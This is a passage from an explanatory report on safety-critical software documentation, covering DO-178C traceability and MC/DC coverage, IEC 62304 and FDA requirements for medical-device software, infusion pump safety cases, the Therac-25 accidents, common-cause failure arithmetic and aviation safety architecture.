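- Source code: Two short routines, one for each low-level requirement.
- Tests T-40.1 to T-40.9: Simulated landings on dry and flooded runways, including one in which the aircraft bounces.

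The trace data link each item to the ones above and below it. A reviewer can follow the links down from S-12 to check whether the engineers have left anything out, such as a test of the three-second rule, and follow them up from the code to check whether the programmers have added anything that nobody asked for. Rushby finds the same two aims in the standard's objectives for high-level requirements, which should cover everything in the system requirements and contain nothing extraneous.

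A derived requirement is one that comes from the design work instead of from a requirement above it. For example, S-12 does not mention broken sensors, so the software engineers might add H-41: "If the wheel-speed sensor fails, treat the wheel as not turning." Even at Level D, the company has to pass derived requirements back to the safety engineers, who may know something the programmers don't. They would probably accept H-41, because the brakes would then start working three seconds after touchdown. If H-41 treated the wheel as turning, a broken sensor would switch off the protection against burst tyres.

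The links also help engineers find what a change affects. If the airline's experience shows that two seconds would be better than three, engineers can follow the trace data to the number 300 in the code and to the tests that depend on it. The FAA expects a change impact analysis for changes to software it has already approved. This analysis determines how far the effects of a change reach and what the company has to verify again. The company summarises the results in its certification plan or accomplishment summary.

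A link shows only that somebody connected two items, and the connection may be wrong. Suppose an engineer later slows the counter routine to run every 20 milliseconds. Counting to 300 then takes six seconds, although every link is still in place. DO-178C therefore treats traceability as only one of several objectives. At Level D, high-level requirements must be traceable to the system requirements, comply with them, and be accurate and consistent. At Level C, they must also be verifiable and follow the company's standards, and any algorithms in them must be accurate. Level B adds compatibility with the aircraft's computer.

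### What test coverage shows

Under DO-178C, testers write tests from the requirements, run them, and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. This measurement is called structural coverage analysis. Holloway insists that it is a check on the tests, though people often describe it as a kind of testing. If the tests already cover enough of the code, the company needs no more tests.

The rule in L-40.2, *pedal AND (turning OR settled)*, illustrates the three grades of coverage. Statement coverage, required at Level C, means the tests have run every statement in the program at least once. For this rule, a single test in which the brake valve opens would be enough. Decision coverage, required at Level B, means every decision has come out both true and false, and the tests have used every entry and exit point. A second test, with the pedal released, would supply the false result.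 But the aircraft might not have settled in either test, so the tests could miss a broken three-second counter.

Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 to 4 below meet this requirement.

| Test | Pedal pressed | Wheel turning | Aircraft settled | Correct result | Result if the programmer forgets the brackets |
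|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Brake | Brake |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Don't brake | Don't brake |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Don't brake | Don't brake |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Brake | Brake |
| 5 (not needed for MC/DC) | No | No | Yes | Don't brake | Brake |

Only the pedal differs between tests 1 and 2, and the result changes, so the pedal affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the turning wheel, and tests 3 and 4 for the settled aircraft. A decision with *n* separate conditions usually needs *n* + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2<sup>*n*</sup>. For ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

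The committee that wrote DO-178B, the previous edition, chose MC/DC because of this saving. According to the official rationale quoted by Holloway, the committee wanted companies to explore all the logic in Level A software but recognised that this was impractical, so it settled on a method that three aircraft programmes had borrowed from hardware logic testing.

The last column of the table shows what MC/DC can miss. Many programming languages evaluate AND before OR unless brackets change the order. Without the brackets, the rule becomes *(pedal AND turning) OR settled*. Tests 1 to 4 still give the right results and satisfy MC/DC for the faulty rule, but the brakes now come on whenever the aircraft has been on the ground for three seconds, even if nobody is pressing the pedal. The crew would discover this error as soon as they tried to taxi, but a similar error in a rule that matters once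 in 10,000 flights could stay hidden for years. Test 5, written from the requirement, would catch the missing brackets, and a code standard that requires brackets might too, but full MC/DC coverage does not guarantee that a project has either.

Coverage analysis can't detect missing code either. If the programmer left out the three-second rule, the decision would have only two conditions, and three tests would cover it completely. A test based on H-40, with a sliding wheel, would expose the omission. If three seconds was the wrong figure to begin with, neither the tests nor the coverage analysis would show it.

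Coverage analysis is better at finding code that the tests never reached. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. For example, a programmer might have left in a routine that releases the brakes during factory checks. No requirement mentions it, so no test based on the requirements would look for it. Holloway reports that, according to the standard's supporting material, one purpose of structural coverage is to expose such unintended functions.

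### The argument that DO-178C leaves out

The official rationale explains less about the lower grades of coverage. For Level C, it states only that the committee "deemed" statement coverage satisfactory. Many other objectives have no published reason. In 2012, NASA and the FAA began a project called Explicate '78 to reconstruct the standard's implicit argument. Holloway and Graydon drew the argument in a variant of GSN, using the standard's own wording where they could and not guessing at missing reasons.

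At Level D, the top claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. This rests on the claims that the high-level requirements are a satisfactory version of the system requirements and that the finished program satisfies those high-level requirements.

A separate "confidence argument" gives reasons for trusting the evidence. It covers planning, checks on the verification work, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority. It also includes most of what Level C adds on detailed design and code, and everything that Level A adds to Level B. Much of the extra work at higher levels therefore gives the company better grounds for believing the same claims about the product.

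Holloway and Graydon had more trouble with the reasons for each step. For example, they found no explanation of why three properties of the high-level requirements are enough at Level D, so their diagram merely states that they are. The committee's members had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed much less about why, and still less about which objectives belonged at which level. A fuller argument would therefore have had to credit the committee with a consensus it had not reached.

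The reasons for some of DO-178C's rules are easy to guess. Rushby suggests that requiring high-level requirements to be verifiable makes the other checks on them more trustworthy, even though it does not directly show that they are right. But guesses do not help much when a company wants to use a different method. DO-178C allows this if the company can explain why the method meets the objectives, which, as Rushby points out, is difficult when the standard does not explain its own methods. Holloway and Graydon suspect that the missing reasons also contribute to the differences that companies report between assessors.

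The reconstruction also reveals an assumption that some critics of the standard have missed. The top claim is about safety, but the evidence below it is only about correctness, and correct software can be unsafe. The step from correctness to safety works if the requirements already include everything needed for safety, and DO-178C relies on a separate process, run by the aircraft's safety engineers, to ensure that they do. If those engineers had left the three-second rule out of S-12, the company could have met all 71 objectives and still delivered an aircraft that might not brake on a flooded runway. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would work badly in an industry where software developers usually write their own requirements.

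A smaller gap is that DO-178C describes the records as unambiguous, complete, verifiable, consistent, modifiable and traceable, but its objectives do not require companies to demonstrate all of these qualities. For example, no objective directly requires anyone to show that the high-level requirements are complete. Holloway and Graydon had to include the six qualities in the argument as an assumption, although every branch of it ends in these records.

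They acknowledge that their version of the argument is not the only possible one. Reviewers, including the FAA's former chief scientist for software, suggested changes but raised no strong doubts about whether it represented the standard fairly. It is harder to judge whether the argument is adequate. The main claims seemed reasonable to them in the abstract, but they could not assess the details without the records of a real project. They saw this as supporting the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product.

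Hawkins, Habli and colleagues (2013), in *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification*, compared building an assurance case with following prescriptive guidelines, using the software of an aircraft wheel-braking system as their example. They concluded that the two approaches complement each other, and that an explicit argument is valuable even for a company following a prescriptive standard because it explains how the evidence supports the claim of safety.

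The imaginary brake software shows what such an argument might add. Under DO-178C, S-12 goes through the same checks as a Level A requirement about the format of a maintenance message. An author arguing that the brakes will not come on by themselves would have to look for every way they could, and would have a good reason to write test 5. But Hawkins and colleagues compared the two approaches only on paper, and did not measure whether either finds more errors or what each costs.

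### The standard's record

The strongest evidence for DO-178C is how rarely aircraft software has gone wrong. Holloway wrote in 2012 that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. Warning systems that depend heavily on software had also nearly eliminated what used to be one of the most common kinds of accident, in which crews flew working aircraft into the ground.

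In 2012, the authorities had not yet formally recognised DO-178C, so this record covers software developed under its predecessors, mainly DO-178B, which introduced the five levels in 1992. Because DO-178C updates DO-178B rather than rewriting it, some of the credit probably carries over. But almost every airliner since 1992 has used software developed under the same standard, so there is no comparison group. Airliners also have backup systems, trained crews and investigators who follow up incidents. It is therefore impossible to tell from the record how much of the safety comes from the standard, let alone which of the 71 objectives matter.

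The record also depends on what counts as a software error. Many safety engineers believe that most software-related accidents come from wrong requirements rather than wrong code. Consistent with this view, Rushby observed that investigators had traced some serious aviation incidents to faulty requirements but none to faulty software. But DO-178C takes the system requirements as given, so an accident caused by a bad requirement does not count against it. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, as its designers had specified.

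The good record is therefore decent evidence that companies following the standard reliably turn requirements into code. It is much weaker evidence that they started with the right requirements. Rushby adds that past experience becomes a weaker guide as new kinds of systems and methods of checking them appear. Holloway and Graydon doubt that safety assessment and software development can stay separate indefinitely. As software takes over more of an aircraft's functions, its developers may need to work much more closely with safety assessors.

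## What medical-device software makers must document

DO-178C assumes that separate safety engineers have already worked out how a failure could hurt people. Medical-device companies usually do that work themselves and also write the software. Their records therefore start with possible injuries to patients, and they must connect each one to the code that could cause it.

### How the records fit together

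The risk management file covers the whole device, including its hardware, instructions and users. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical-device risks, defines what goes into the file. The FDA's 2023 guidance on software documentation, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions*, recommends that makers follow the standard.

The file begins with a plan in which the maker must set criteria for accepting risks before evaluating any. The risk assessment then lists each hazard and the sequences of events that could expose someone to it. ISO 14971 calls this exposure a hazardous situation. For the kettle described earlier, it would be a toddler standing underneath as the kettle tips.

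The maker estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, chooses measures to reduce the risk, and checks that they work. If the remaining risk is unacceptable and can't be reduced further, the maker must show that the device's benefits outweigh that risk. In a final report, the maker confirms that it followed the plan and judges the remaining risk of the device as a whole.

IEC 62304 covers the software records and describes five processes: development, maintenance, risk management, configuration management and problem resolution. In the risk management process, software engineers look for ways the program could contribute to each hazardous situation and add what they find to the file for the whole device. CENELEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the European text of an amendment to the standard, specifies that IEC 62304 does not cover the validation and final release of a device,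 even one that consists entirely of software. A maker can therefore comply with the standard and still have a program that doctors cannot use safely.

The regulator sees a selection of these records. In the United States, many moderate-risk devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. In Europe, the reviewer is usually a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised for this work. The FDA warns makers against writing design records long after the design work, because this raises doubts about whether they controlled the design.

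### Software safety classes

IEC 62304 has three software safety classes, based on the injury a software failure could lead to. Each higher class requires all the records of the class below it, plus others.

| Class | Worst result of a software failure | Main records it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk | Development plan, requirements, results of tests on the whole program, known defects, released versions, maintenance plan, problem reports |
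| B | An injury that is not serious | Architecture, checks on individual units, tests of units working together, software causes of hazardous situations, links from those causes to risk controls and tests |
| C | Death or serious injury | Detailed design of each unit and its interfaces, coding standards and tools, stricter acceptance criteria for units, separation between parts where safety depends on it |

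A serious injury threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical treatment to prevent permanent damage. The maker must treat the software as Class C until it has chosen a class. A unit is a part of the program that the maker does not divide further. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical-device regulation, wonders what a detailed design of a unit is supposed to contain, since designing software mostly means dividing it into parts.

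When choosing a class, the maker must assume that the software will fail. Engineers have no agreed way to estimate how often a program will fail, so under the standard the maker can't argue that a dangerous failure is too unlikely to matter. The maker may count only safeguards outside the software, such as a mechanical valve or a hospital procedure. If these make the risk acceptable, the software is Class A. Otherwise, it is Class B or C, depending on how serious the injury could be.

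The Johner Institute finds that manufacturers often overlook that this rule is only for choosing a class. The rule also doesn't mean that harm is certain. For example, an infusion pump, which delivers drugs or other fluids into a patient's body, might have software that sounds an alarm when the battery is low. The rule assumes the alarm never sounds. But if the battery runs down in one infusion in 200, and nurses on their rounds notice in time in nine cases out of ten, a patient comes to harm in one infusion in 2,000. The maker then has to decide whether that risk is acceptable, which depends on what the pump delivers, because interrupting a drug that keeps the heart going is much more serious than delaying a feed.

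A general-purpose hospital pump will almost certainly be Class C because it has to deliver some fluids quickly, and morphine delivered at that speed could kill a patient. A pump for a single drug might have a narrow tube that physically prevents a dangerous dose. The maker could count that tube as a safeguard outside the software against overdoses, but would still have to consider what happens if the pump stops.

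The standard's decision diagram has a confusing question about whether a software failure results in unacceptable risk. The Johner Institute points out that anyone who took it literally would put all software in Class A, because nobody may sell a device with an unacceptable risk. The question makes sense only if the maker answers it before counting the protection that the software itself provides.

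### Software that someone else wrote

Most devices contain software that the maker did not write, such as an operating system. IEC 62304 calls it "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers generally available software not developed for use in a medical device, and older software, including the maker's own, that lacks adequate development records.

For every such item, in any class, the maker must record its name, supplier and exact version. For classes B and C, the maker must also state what the item has to do, how well it has to perform, and what hardware and software it needs. If a failure of the item could contribute to a hazardous situation, the maker must read the supplier's published list of defects and assess whether any of them matter. The maintenance plan must explain how the maker will deal with updates and with products the supplier no longer supports.

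Suppose the supplier of a pump's operating system reports that the system's clock stops after 50 days without a restart. This may not matter in a pump that nurses switch off between patients, but a pump in intensive care could stop during an infusion. The maker could require monthly restarts, install a corrected version or add a separate circuit that detects the stopped clock. It can use the version record to identify the affected pumps.

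These records show what the device maker expects of the software, but little about how well the supplier built it. Under DO-178C, which is stricter, off-the-shelf software on an aircraft should meet the same objectives as the aircraft's other software, with extra evidence where the supplier's records fall short. Device makers can use ordinary commercial software more easily, but they depend on suppliers to find and publish defects.

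The 2015 amendment also lets makers keep using software that predates the current version of the standard. They have to review experience from its use, identify the gaps in their records, decide which gaps to fill, and justify continued use.

### One hazard, from the patient to the test

The FDA's *White Paper* (2010) on infusion pumps describes "key bounce", a defect that occasionally made a pump register one press of the zero key as two. If a nurse enters a rate of 10 millilitres per hour and the pump registers 100, the patient receives ten times the intended dose.

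When someone presses a key, the metal contacts beneath it can bounce for a few thousandths of a second. A fast processor may count each bounce as a new press, so the software has to wait until the contacts settle. A hypothetical device maker might record the problem as follows, using labels like those in the FDA's 2023 guidance.

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard HAZ-07 | The pump delivers too much of a drug. |
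| Sequence of events | The nurse presses 1 and 0. The pump registers 1, 0 and 0. The nurse doesn't notice and starts the infusion. |
| Hazardous situation | The patient receives morphine at 100 millilitres per hour instead of 10. |
| Harm | The patient stops breathing and may die. |
| Software cause | The keypad routine does not wait long enough for the contacts to settle. |
| Risk control, requirement SRS-31 | After a key press, the software shall ignore that key until its contacts have stayed open for 40 milliseconds. |
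| Design SDS-31 | Read the key every 5 milliseconds. Accept a new press only after eight "open" readings in a row. |
| Unit test UT-31 | Feed the routine recordings of bouncing contacts. It registers one press for each recording. |
| System test SYS-31 | A machine presses every key 10,000 times on new and worn keypads. The pump registers 10,000 digits for each key. |

For Class B and C software, IEC 62304 requires makers to trace each hazardous situation to the relevant part of the software, then to the specific cause, the risk control and the test.

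The FDA expects evidence that the maker has implemented each control and that the control reduces the risk. UT-31 shows that the programmers built the delay, but not whether 40 milliseconds is long enough. That depends on how long the contacts bounce in a keypad after years of use, so SYS-31 includes worn keypads.

The maker also has to check whether the control creates a new hazard. A delay of 200 milliseconds would deal with worn keys more reliably, but the pump might then miss the second zero when a nurse quickly types 100, and deliver a tenth of the dose. The file therefore needs an entry for underdoses too, and the maker should test the keypad with people who type fast.

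Many pumps also store limits for each drug and warn the nurse if a rate is too high. A limit of 20 millilitres per hour for morphine would catch the false 100, whether it came from a key bounce or the nurse's own typing mistake. But it would miss a bounce that turns 1 into 11. In its December 2014 final guidance on infusion pumps, the FDA adds that nurses may stop paying attention to limits they often have to override. The maker needs evidence from trials with nurses and has to record the remaining risk.

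### Starting from harm or from requirements

The imaginary brake records in the previous section linked each system requirement to its code and tests. An engineer could see which requirement a routine was for, but would have to ask the safety engineers what might happen to the passengers if it failed. The pump's records contain that information. Suppose nurses complain that the keys feel slow, and a programmer suggests cutting the delay to 10 milliseconds. Links that start from requirements would show only that this violates SRS-31, but the pump's links start from harm, so they show that the change could kill a patient.

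Starting from harm can also reveal a missing requirement. If nobody had written SRS-31, every other requirement could still have matching code and a passing test. An engineer who asks how a patient might receive ten times the intended dose is more likely to think of the keypad, but may still miss it, because the method depends on someone imagining the right sequence of events. Knowing about past accidents helps engineers do this, and the FDA's 2014 guidance lists failure of this keypad protection among the possible causes of a wrong dose.

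Tracing from harms to their causes is less useful for finding code that should not be there, such as a leftover factory routine that runs the pump's motor at full speed. The routine will appear in the risk file only if someone thinks of it as a possible cause of an overdose. DO-178C's coverage analysis would probably find it at Level C or above. IEC 62304 also requires links between requirements and tests, but it sets no target for how much of the code the tests must exercise.

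### What the FDA expects to see

The FDA's 2023 guidance replaced the three "levels of concern" used since 2005 with two documentation levels. A device needs Enhanced documentation if a software failure or flaw could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury. Otherwise, Basic documentation is enough. The maker must judge this risk before counting any risk controls, and must consider foreseeable misuse and weak cybersecurity.

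The guidance asks for ten kinds of documentation. Seven are the same at both levels:

- the chosen level and the reasons for it
- a description of the software
- the risk management file
- the software requirements
- diagrams of the system and software architecture
- a history of the versions tested
- a list of unresolved defects, with reasons for not fixing them

The other three differ.

| Documentation | Basic | Enhanced |
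|---|---|---|
| Detailed software design | The maker keeps it and provides it if the FDA asks | Part of the submission |
| Development, configuration management and maintenance | Summaries, or a declaration that the maker follows the relevant parts of IEC 62304 | Summaries plus the full configuration management and maintenance plans, or a broader declaration |
| Testing | A summary of all tests, with full procedures and results for tests of the whole system | The same, plus full procedures and results for tests of individual units and of units working together |

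The FDA's examples show how much the required documentation depends on the intended use. An app that notifies people of an irregular heart rhythm needs only Basic documentation, because it is not meant to replace normal diagnosis and the absence of a notification is not meant to show that the user is healthy. A program that screens images of the retina for disease needs Enhanced documentation, because a false result could lead to serious injury. An implanted blood-pressure sensor needs only Basic documentation because, although the implant itself is risky, its software runs on a reader outside the body.

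This test can give a different result from IEC 62304. The narrow tube might qualify the pump for a lower safety class under IEC 62304, but the FDA would ignore the tube when choosing a documentation level. The FDA acknowledges that the two schemes categorise software differently, and does not ask for a declaration of conformity to the whole standard.

FDA reviewers receive more of the evidence than aviation regulators do. Under DO-178C, the authority receives three documents and reviews a sample of the rest at the company. Even at the Basic level, an FDA submission includes the hazards, the requirements and detailed test results, but not source code. The guidance is not legally binding, and makers may provide different documentation if it satisfies the law.

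### Safety cases for infusion pumps

None of these records has to contain an overall argument that the device is safe, but the FDA decided to ask for one for infusion pumps. From 2005 to 2009, it received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with the pumps, including more than 500 deaths, according to OHS Online's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010). Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in the same period. Fourteen were Class I, the FDA's most serious category, for products with a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death. The FDA said user error might explain some of the reported events, but it traced many to poor design. It had been handling pump failures case by case, and the same problems kept recurring.

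In April 2010, the FDA published draft guidance on infusion pumps and began testing the use of safety cases, which it calls safety assurance cases. It explained its reasons in *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a statement it prepared to get approval for the extra paperwork. A reviewer would probably miss something important without a systematic account of how a new pump differs from an older one and how the differences affect safety. Makers who modified a pump also tended to analyse only the part they had changed. A safety case for the whole pump would let them see what else the change might affect.

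The final guidance of 2014 recommends that the top claim specify who will use the pump and under what conditions. The maker then argues that it has dealt with the causes of four hazards:

- delivery errors, such as too much of a drug, too little or a late dose
- the wrong drug
- biological or chemical contamination
- physical injuries, such as burns, electric shocks or air bubbles in the blood

The FDA gives examples of what can cause hazards, from kinked tubes to children and pets tampering with a pump at home, but expects makers to look for other causes. It recommends that makers also argue separately, in a "confidence case", that their hazard analysis is complete. They should justify their criteria for accepting each safety control. They should also show that every hazardous situation has at least one control, with evidence that the control works in the final design. The FDA checks these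 arguments against reports from pumps already in use.

Under the guidance, the maker should also provide a static analysis of all the pump's software, in which a tool examines the code without running it. For each defect left unfixed, the maker should look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. For example, a maker that finds a counting error in one list of data should provide evidence that it has checked all the other lists.

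Estimates of the work needed to prepare a safety case vary widely. The FDA calculated about 112 hours, or $7,280, per submission. One commenter estimated 560 hours for an experienced team, allowing ten hours for each of the 56 hazards in the draft guidance. Another surveyed manufacturers informally and got an average of 12.83 months of one person's work, with a maximum of 36 months. The FDA kept its estimate, replying that much of the work was identifying hazards and controls, which other rules already required. The FDA and the commenters may both be right if some companies had not been doing that work thoroughly.

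The Gray Sheet's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010) reported that, according to the FDA, the first safety cases for infusion pumps had not been particularly successful. The trade publication separately reported that the official in charge of reviewing the pumps said preparing safety cases was slowing down submissions.

The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* describes a pilot programme of 30 submissions between April 2010 and August 2012. Manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions, but more pumps received clearance and fewer makers withdrew their submissions. The FDA's own review time did not change significantly. These results are encouraging for the review process, but the FDA gave no figures for them and did not report whether the pumps harmed fewer patients. The safety cases were also not the only change, because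 the FDA began inspecting all 20 registered manufacturers in November 2011.

Recall figures do not settle the question either. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* found that 53% of the pumps' Class I recalls from 2001 to 2017 took place between 2012 and 2015, but many of those pumps probably went on sale before the FDA asked for safety cases. Chen (2026), in *FDA Infusion Pump Recalls*, counted 27 Class I events in 2025, as many as in 2020. Serious problems have continued, but counts depend heavily on the method. *Sustained Reduction in Intravenous Pump Turnaround Time Using Lean Methodology* gives a total of only ten infusion-pump recalls for 2020. Closer scrutiny can also lead to more recalls, and nobody knows how many there would have been without safety cases.

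Software was the most common theme in the recall notices that Chen analysed, followed by alarms. In one recall from 2025, some Baxter pumps were running software for a different version of the pump, which made their flow rates inaccurate. In another, Zyno Medical had released software that it had not validated. Both were failures of configuration management and release control, which IEC 62304 covers for all three of its software safety classes. A good argument about the pump's design would not have prevented either one.

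### The second edition of IEC 62304

The current standard is the 2006 edition with the 2015 amendment. Jama Software, which sells requirements-management tools, says an earlier attempt at a second edition failed because the main parties could not agree. The current project took over that attempt's design specification.

Makers still have to work to the current edition of IEC 62304, and the details of the next one may change. In July 2026, the Johner Institute reported that the working group had received nearly 1,500 comments on its first committee draft and still had to publish a second. The institute did not expect a final draft until 2028, so publication could slip to 2029. The IEC forecast publication in October 2028. Some companies announced the new edition far too early. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* gave a publication date of 12 August 2026, which a later version of the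 page changed to late 2026 or beyond.

The draft replaces the three safety classes with two "software process rigour levels", which determine how thorough the development process and its records must be. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) equates Level I roughly with Class A, and Level II with Classes B and C. Makers would no longer need to decide whether a possible injury is serious, but those with Class B software could have more work. According to the Johner Institute, a German standards committee has discussed letting makers restore much of the distinction between B and C in their development plans. Makers of Class A software may also have more to document, because the first committee draft extends architectural design to all levels, according to a presentation from Qualio, a vendor of quality-management software.

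The same presentation lists new planning requirements for AI and suggests an informative annex on the subject, which would offer guidance that makers need not follow to comply with the standard. According to *Medical device software*, the page on the draft from the British standards body BSI, the scope includes health software that uses machine learning but excludes data quality and the validation of an AI system's "emergent characteristics or functionality". The draft describes training data as having their own life cycle and refers makers to other standards and technical sources. The new edition would cover the requirements, versions and maintenance of the program that flags collapsed lungs. The program's maker would need other evidence that the training X-rays were suitable and that the program had learned to recognise a collapsed lung.

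## How to document a safety architecture

A safety architecture is the arrangement of components, barriers and monitors that keeps a failure from causing harm. A barrier is anything that stops a hazard from reaching people, such as the cage around the factory press. Most projects have an architecture diagram, but it usually shows how the system works when nothing is wrong. A reader who has to judge its safety needs to check five things:

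- the components, including people and any equipment outside the software
- the interfaces, meaning what passes between components and what must never pass
- the hazard that each barrier addresses
- the ways each barrier can fail, both by missing a danger and by acting when it shouldn't
- any cause that could disable several barriers at once

Engineers usually write down a system's components and interfaces because they need to know them to build it. But they can build a system and sell it for years without asking whether its barriers might fail together.

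### The Therac-25

In late 1982, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) began selling the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. It treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died.

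*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) compares the Therac-25 with its predecessor, the Therac-20. The older machine had independent circuits that monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks, which stop a machine from running in an unsafe state. Its hardware could work without the computer, which only added convenience. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, gave the software more responsibility for safety and decided not to duplicate all of those circuits and interlocks.

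The last of the six accidents shows how much depended on a few lines of code. While an operator set up a treatment, the software repeatedly added one to a counter. It checked that the turntable was in the right place only if the counter was not zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so every 256th time it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. An operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, and the full beam came on with no target in place.

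AECL's March 1983 safety analysis used a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The analysis left out software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion, but apparently considered only hardware faults as causes. Leveson and Turner found no justification for the number. A reader could have spotted the omission of software faults by comparing the fault tree with a list of barriers, because AECL had moved one of those barriers into the software.

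Engineers later found related faults in the Therac-20's software. Nobody had noticed them because the machine's interlocks had prevented any injuries. Years of safe use were therefore good evidence that the whole machine was safe, but poor evidence that its software was. A maker that wants to reuse a component should record which barriers guarded against its faults in the earlier system and how often they had to act.

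After the accidents, AECL added a hardware interlock for the turntable and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, the company's later analysis treated any combination of software faults as one event. If software caused a problem, AECL did not assume that other software would catch it. This was a sensible way to handle shared causes, but the company also assumed that every kind of software failure occurred once in 10,000 hours. The sidebar compares this to assigning the same failure rate to every possible fault in a car.

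Even a box labelled "hardware interlock" may represent something that software controls. Looking back after 30 years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson observed that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls them. The description therefore has to show what operates each barrier as well as what the barrier is made of.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous cases. If their failures are independent, one dangerous case in 10,000 (1% of 1%) gets past both.

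Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both. That cause alone lets through 0.1% of cases. Each safeguard also fails independently in 0.9% of cases, so both fail this way in 0.9% of 0.9%, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent safeguards.

In general, if each safeguard misses a fraction *p* of cases, and a fraction *β* of those failures have a shared cause, both miss *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)². Reliability engineers call *β* the beta factor. With *p* at 1%, the results are:

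| Share of failures with a common cause | Cases that get past both safeguards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |
| All | 1% |

Adding safeguards does little to prevent failures with a shared cause. If two safeguards have a tenth of their failures in common, adding a third with the same weakness would only reduce the probability that all of them fail from 0.108% to 0.100%. Halving the share of common failures instead would reduce it to 0.059%.

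Safeguards that share no parts can also fail together, because some cases are harder than others. If 2% of cases are hard, and each of two safeguards misses half of the hard cases and none of the easy ones, each misses 1% of all cases. Even if chance alone decides which hard cases each one misses, a quarter of the hard cases, or 0.5% of all cases, get past both. An attacker who knows which cases are hard would get past both safeguards one time in four.

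An author who multiplies two failure rates therefore needs evidence of independence, and separate test reports for the two safeguards do not provide it. A useful record would contain:

- **Everything the safeguards share**, such as power supplies, sensors, processors, code, data, suppliers and maintenance staff. Requirements belong on this list too, because two teams working from the same mistaken requirement can build the same mistake twice.
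- **Tests of both safeguards on the same dangerous cases**, including hard ones, with a count of the cases that both missed. In 10,000 cases, independent safeguards should produce about one joint miss, while a tenth of failures in common would produce about eleven. To support a figure of 0.01% with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30,000 cases without a single joint miss.
- **Tests with one safeguard switched off**, to confirm that the other still works without it.
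- **A review after every change**, because an engineer who moves two programs onto one server to save money may not know that a safety argument depended on keeping them apart.

### Functions and levels in aviation

Aircraft makers document their architecture under ARP4754B, a guideline for developing aircraft and their systems. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes it, and EUROCAE issues the same text as ED-79B. This development process produces the system requirements and software levels that are then used in DO-178C.

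The maker lists the aircraft's functions, such as slowing down on the ground, and allocates each to one or more systems. Engineers then design each system's architecture and allocate its requirements to hardware and software items. They assign a development assurance level to each function and item, and record the reason for each level.

A good architecture can lower the level that an item needs. The guideline's 2010 edition, *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems*, has separate rules for assigning levels with and without credit for the architecture. The brake computer described earlier is Level A if it can cause a catastrophe by itself. If a catastrophe would require two independent functions to go wrong, the maker can develop one to Level A and the other to at least Level C, or both to Level B.

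The rules recognise two kinds of independence. Functions are independent if they have different requirements, so that one mistaken requirement is unlikely to affect both. Items are independent if their makers develop them differently, for instance with separate teams and different programming languages. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), slides from an FAA conference, shows that the drafters chose to discuss "independence" instead of "dissimilarity". The change makes sense because two very different programs can still rely on the same broken sensor.

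The rule that two Level B functions can together meet a Level A requirement rests on engineering judgement, because no one has measured how often Level B software fails and so there are no failure rates to multiply. In its replies to comments on a 2016 proposal, EASA explained that makers have to address random failures as well as errors in development, manufacture, installation and maintenance. For development errors, EASA translates a target such as one failure in a billion hours into a level of confidence in the development process.

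Aircraft makers also carry out a three-part common cause analysis. Engineers check which items are installed close together, what an outside event such as a fire could damage, and where the same mistake could affect several items. For example, a burst tyre might cut the wires to both the brake computer and its backup if they run side by side behind the wheel. This analysis is especially important because the rules for airliners do not allow any single failure, however unlikely, to cause a catastrophe.

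Adoption of ARP4754B is still in progress. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* lists several kinds of aircraft and equipment for which EASA recognised it in 2025, and SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) further explains parts that may be hard to apply.

### Partitions and monitors

Many aircraft computers run several programs. The imaginary brake computer might also run a minor program that stores messages for mechanics. An error in that program could overwrite the brake program's memory, block a shared data link or occupy the processor for too long. Partitioning prevents such interference. Hardware keeps each program within its own area of memory, and a scheduler gives each a fixed share of the processor's time.

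The architecture description should list every resource the programs share and what protects each one. Engineers can then replace the message program with a deliberately faulty one and check that the brake routine still runs every 10 milliseconds. Under DO-178C, any software that enforces the partition needs at least the same software level as the most critical program it protects, because an error in that software could expose all of them.

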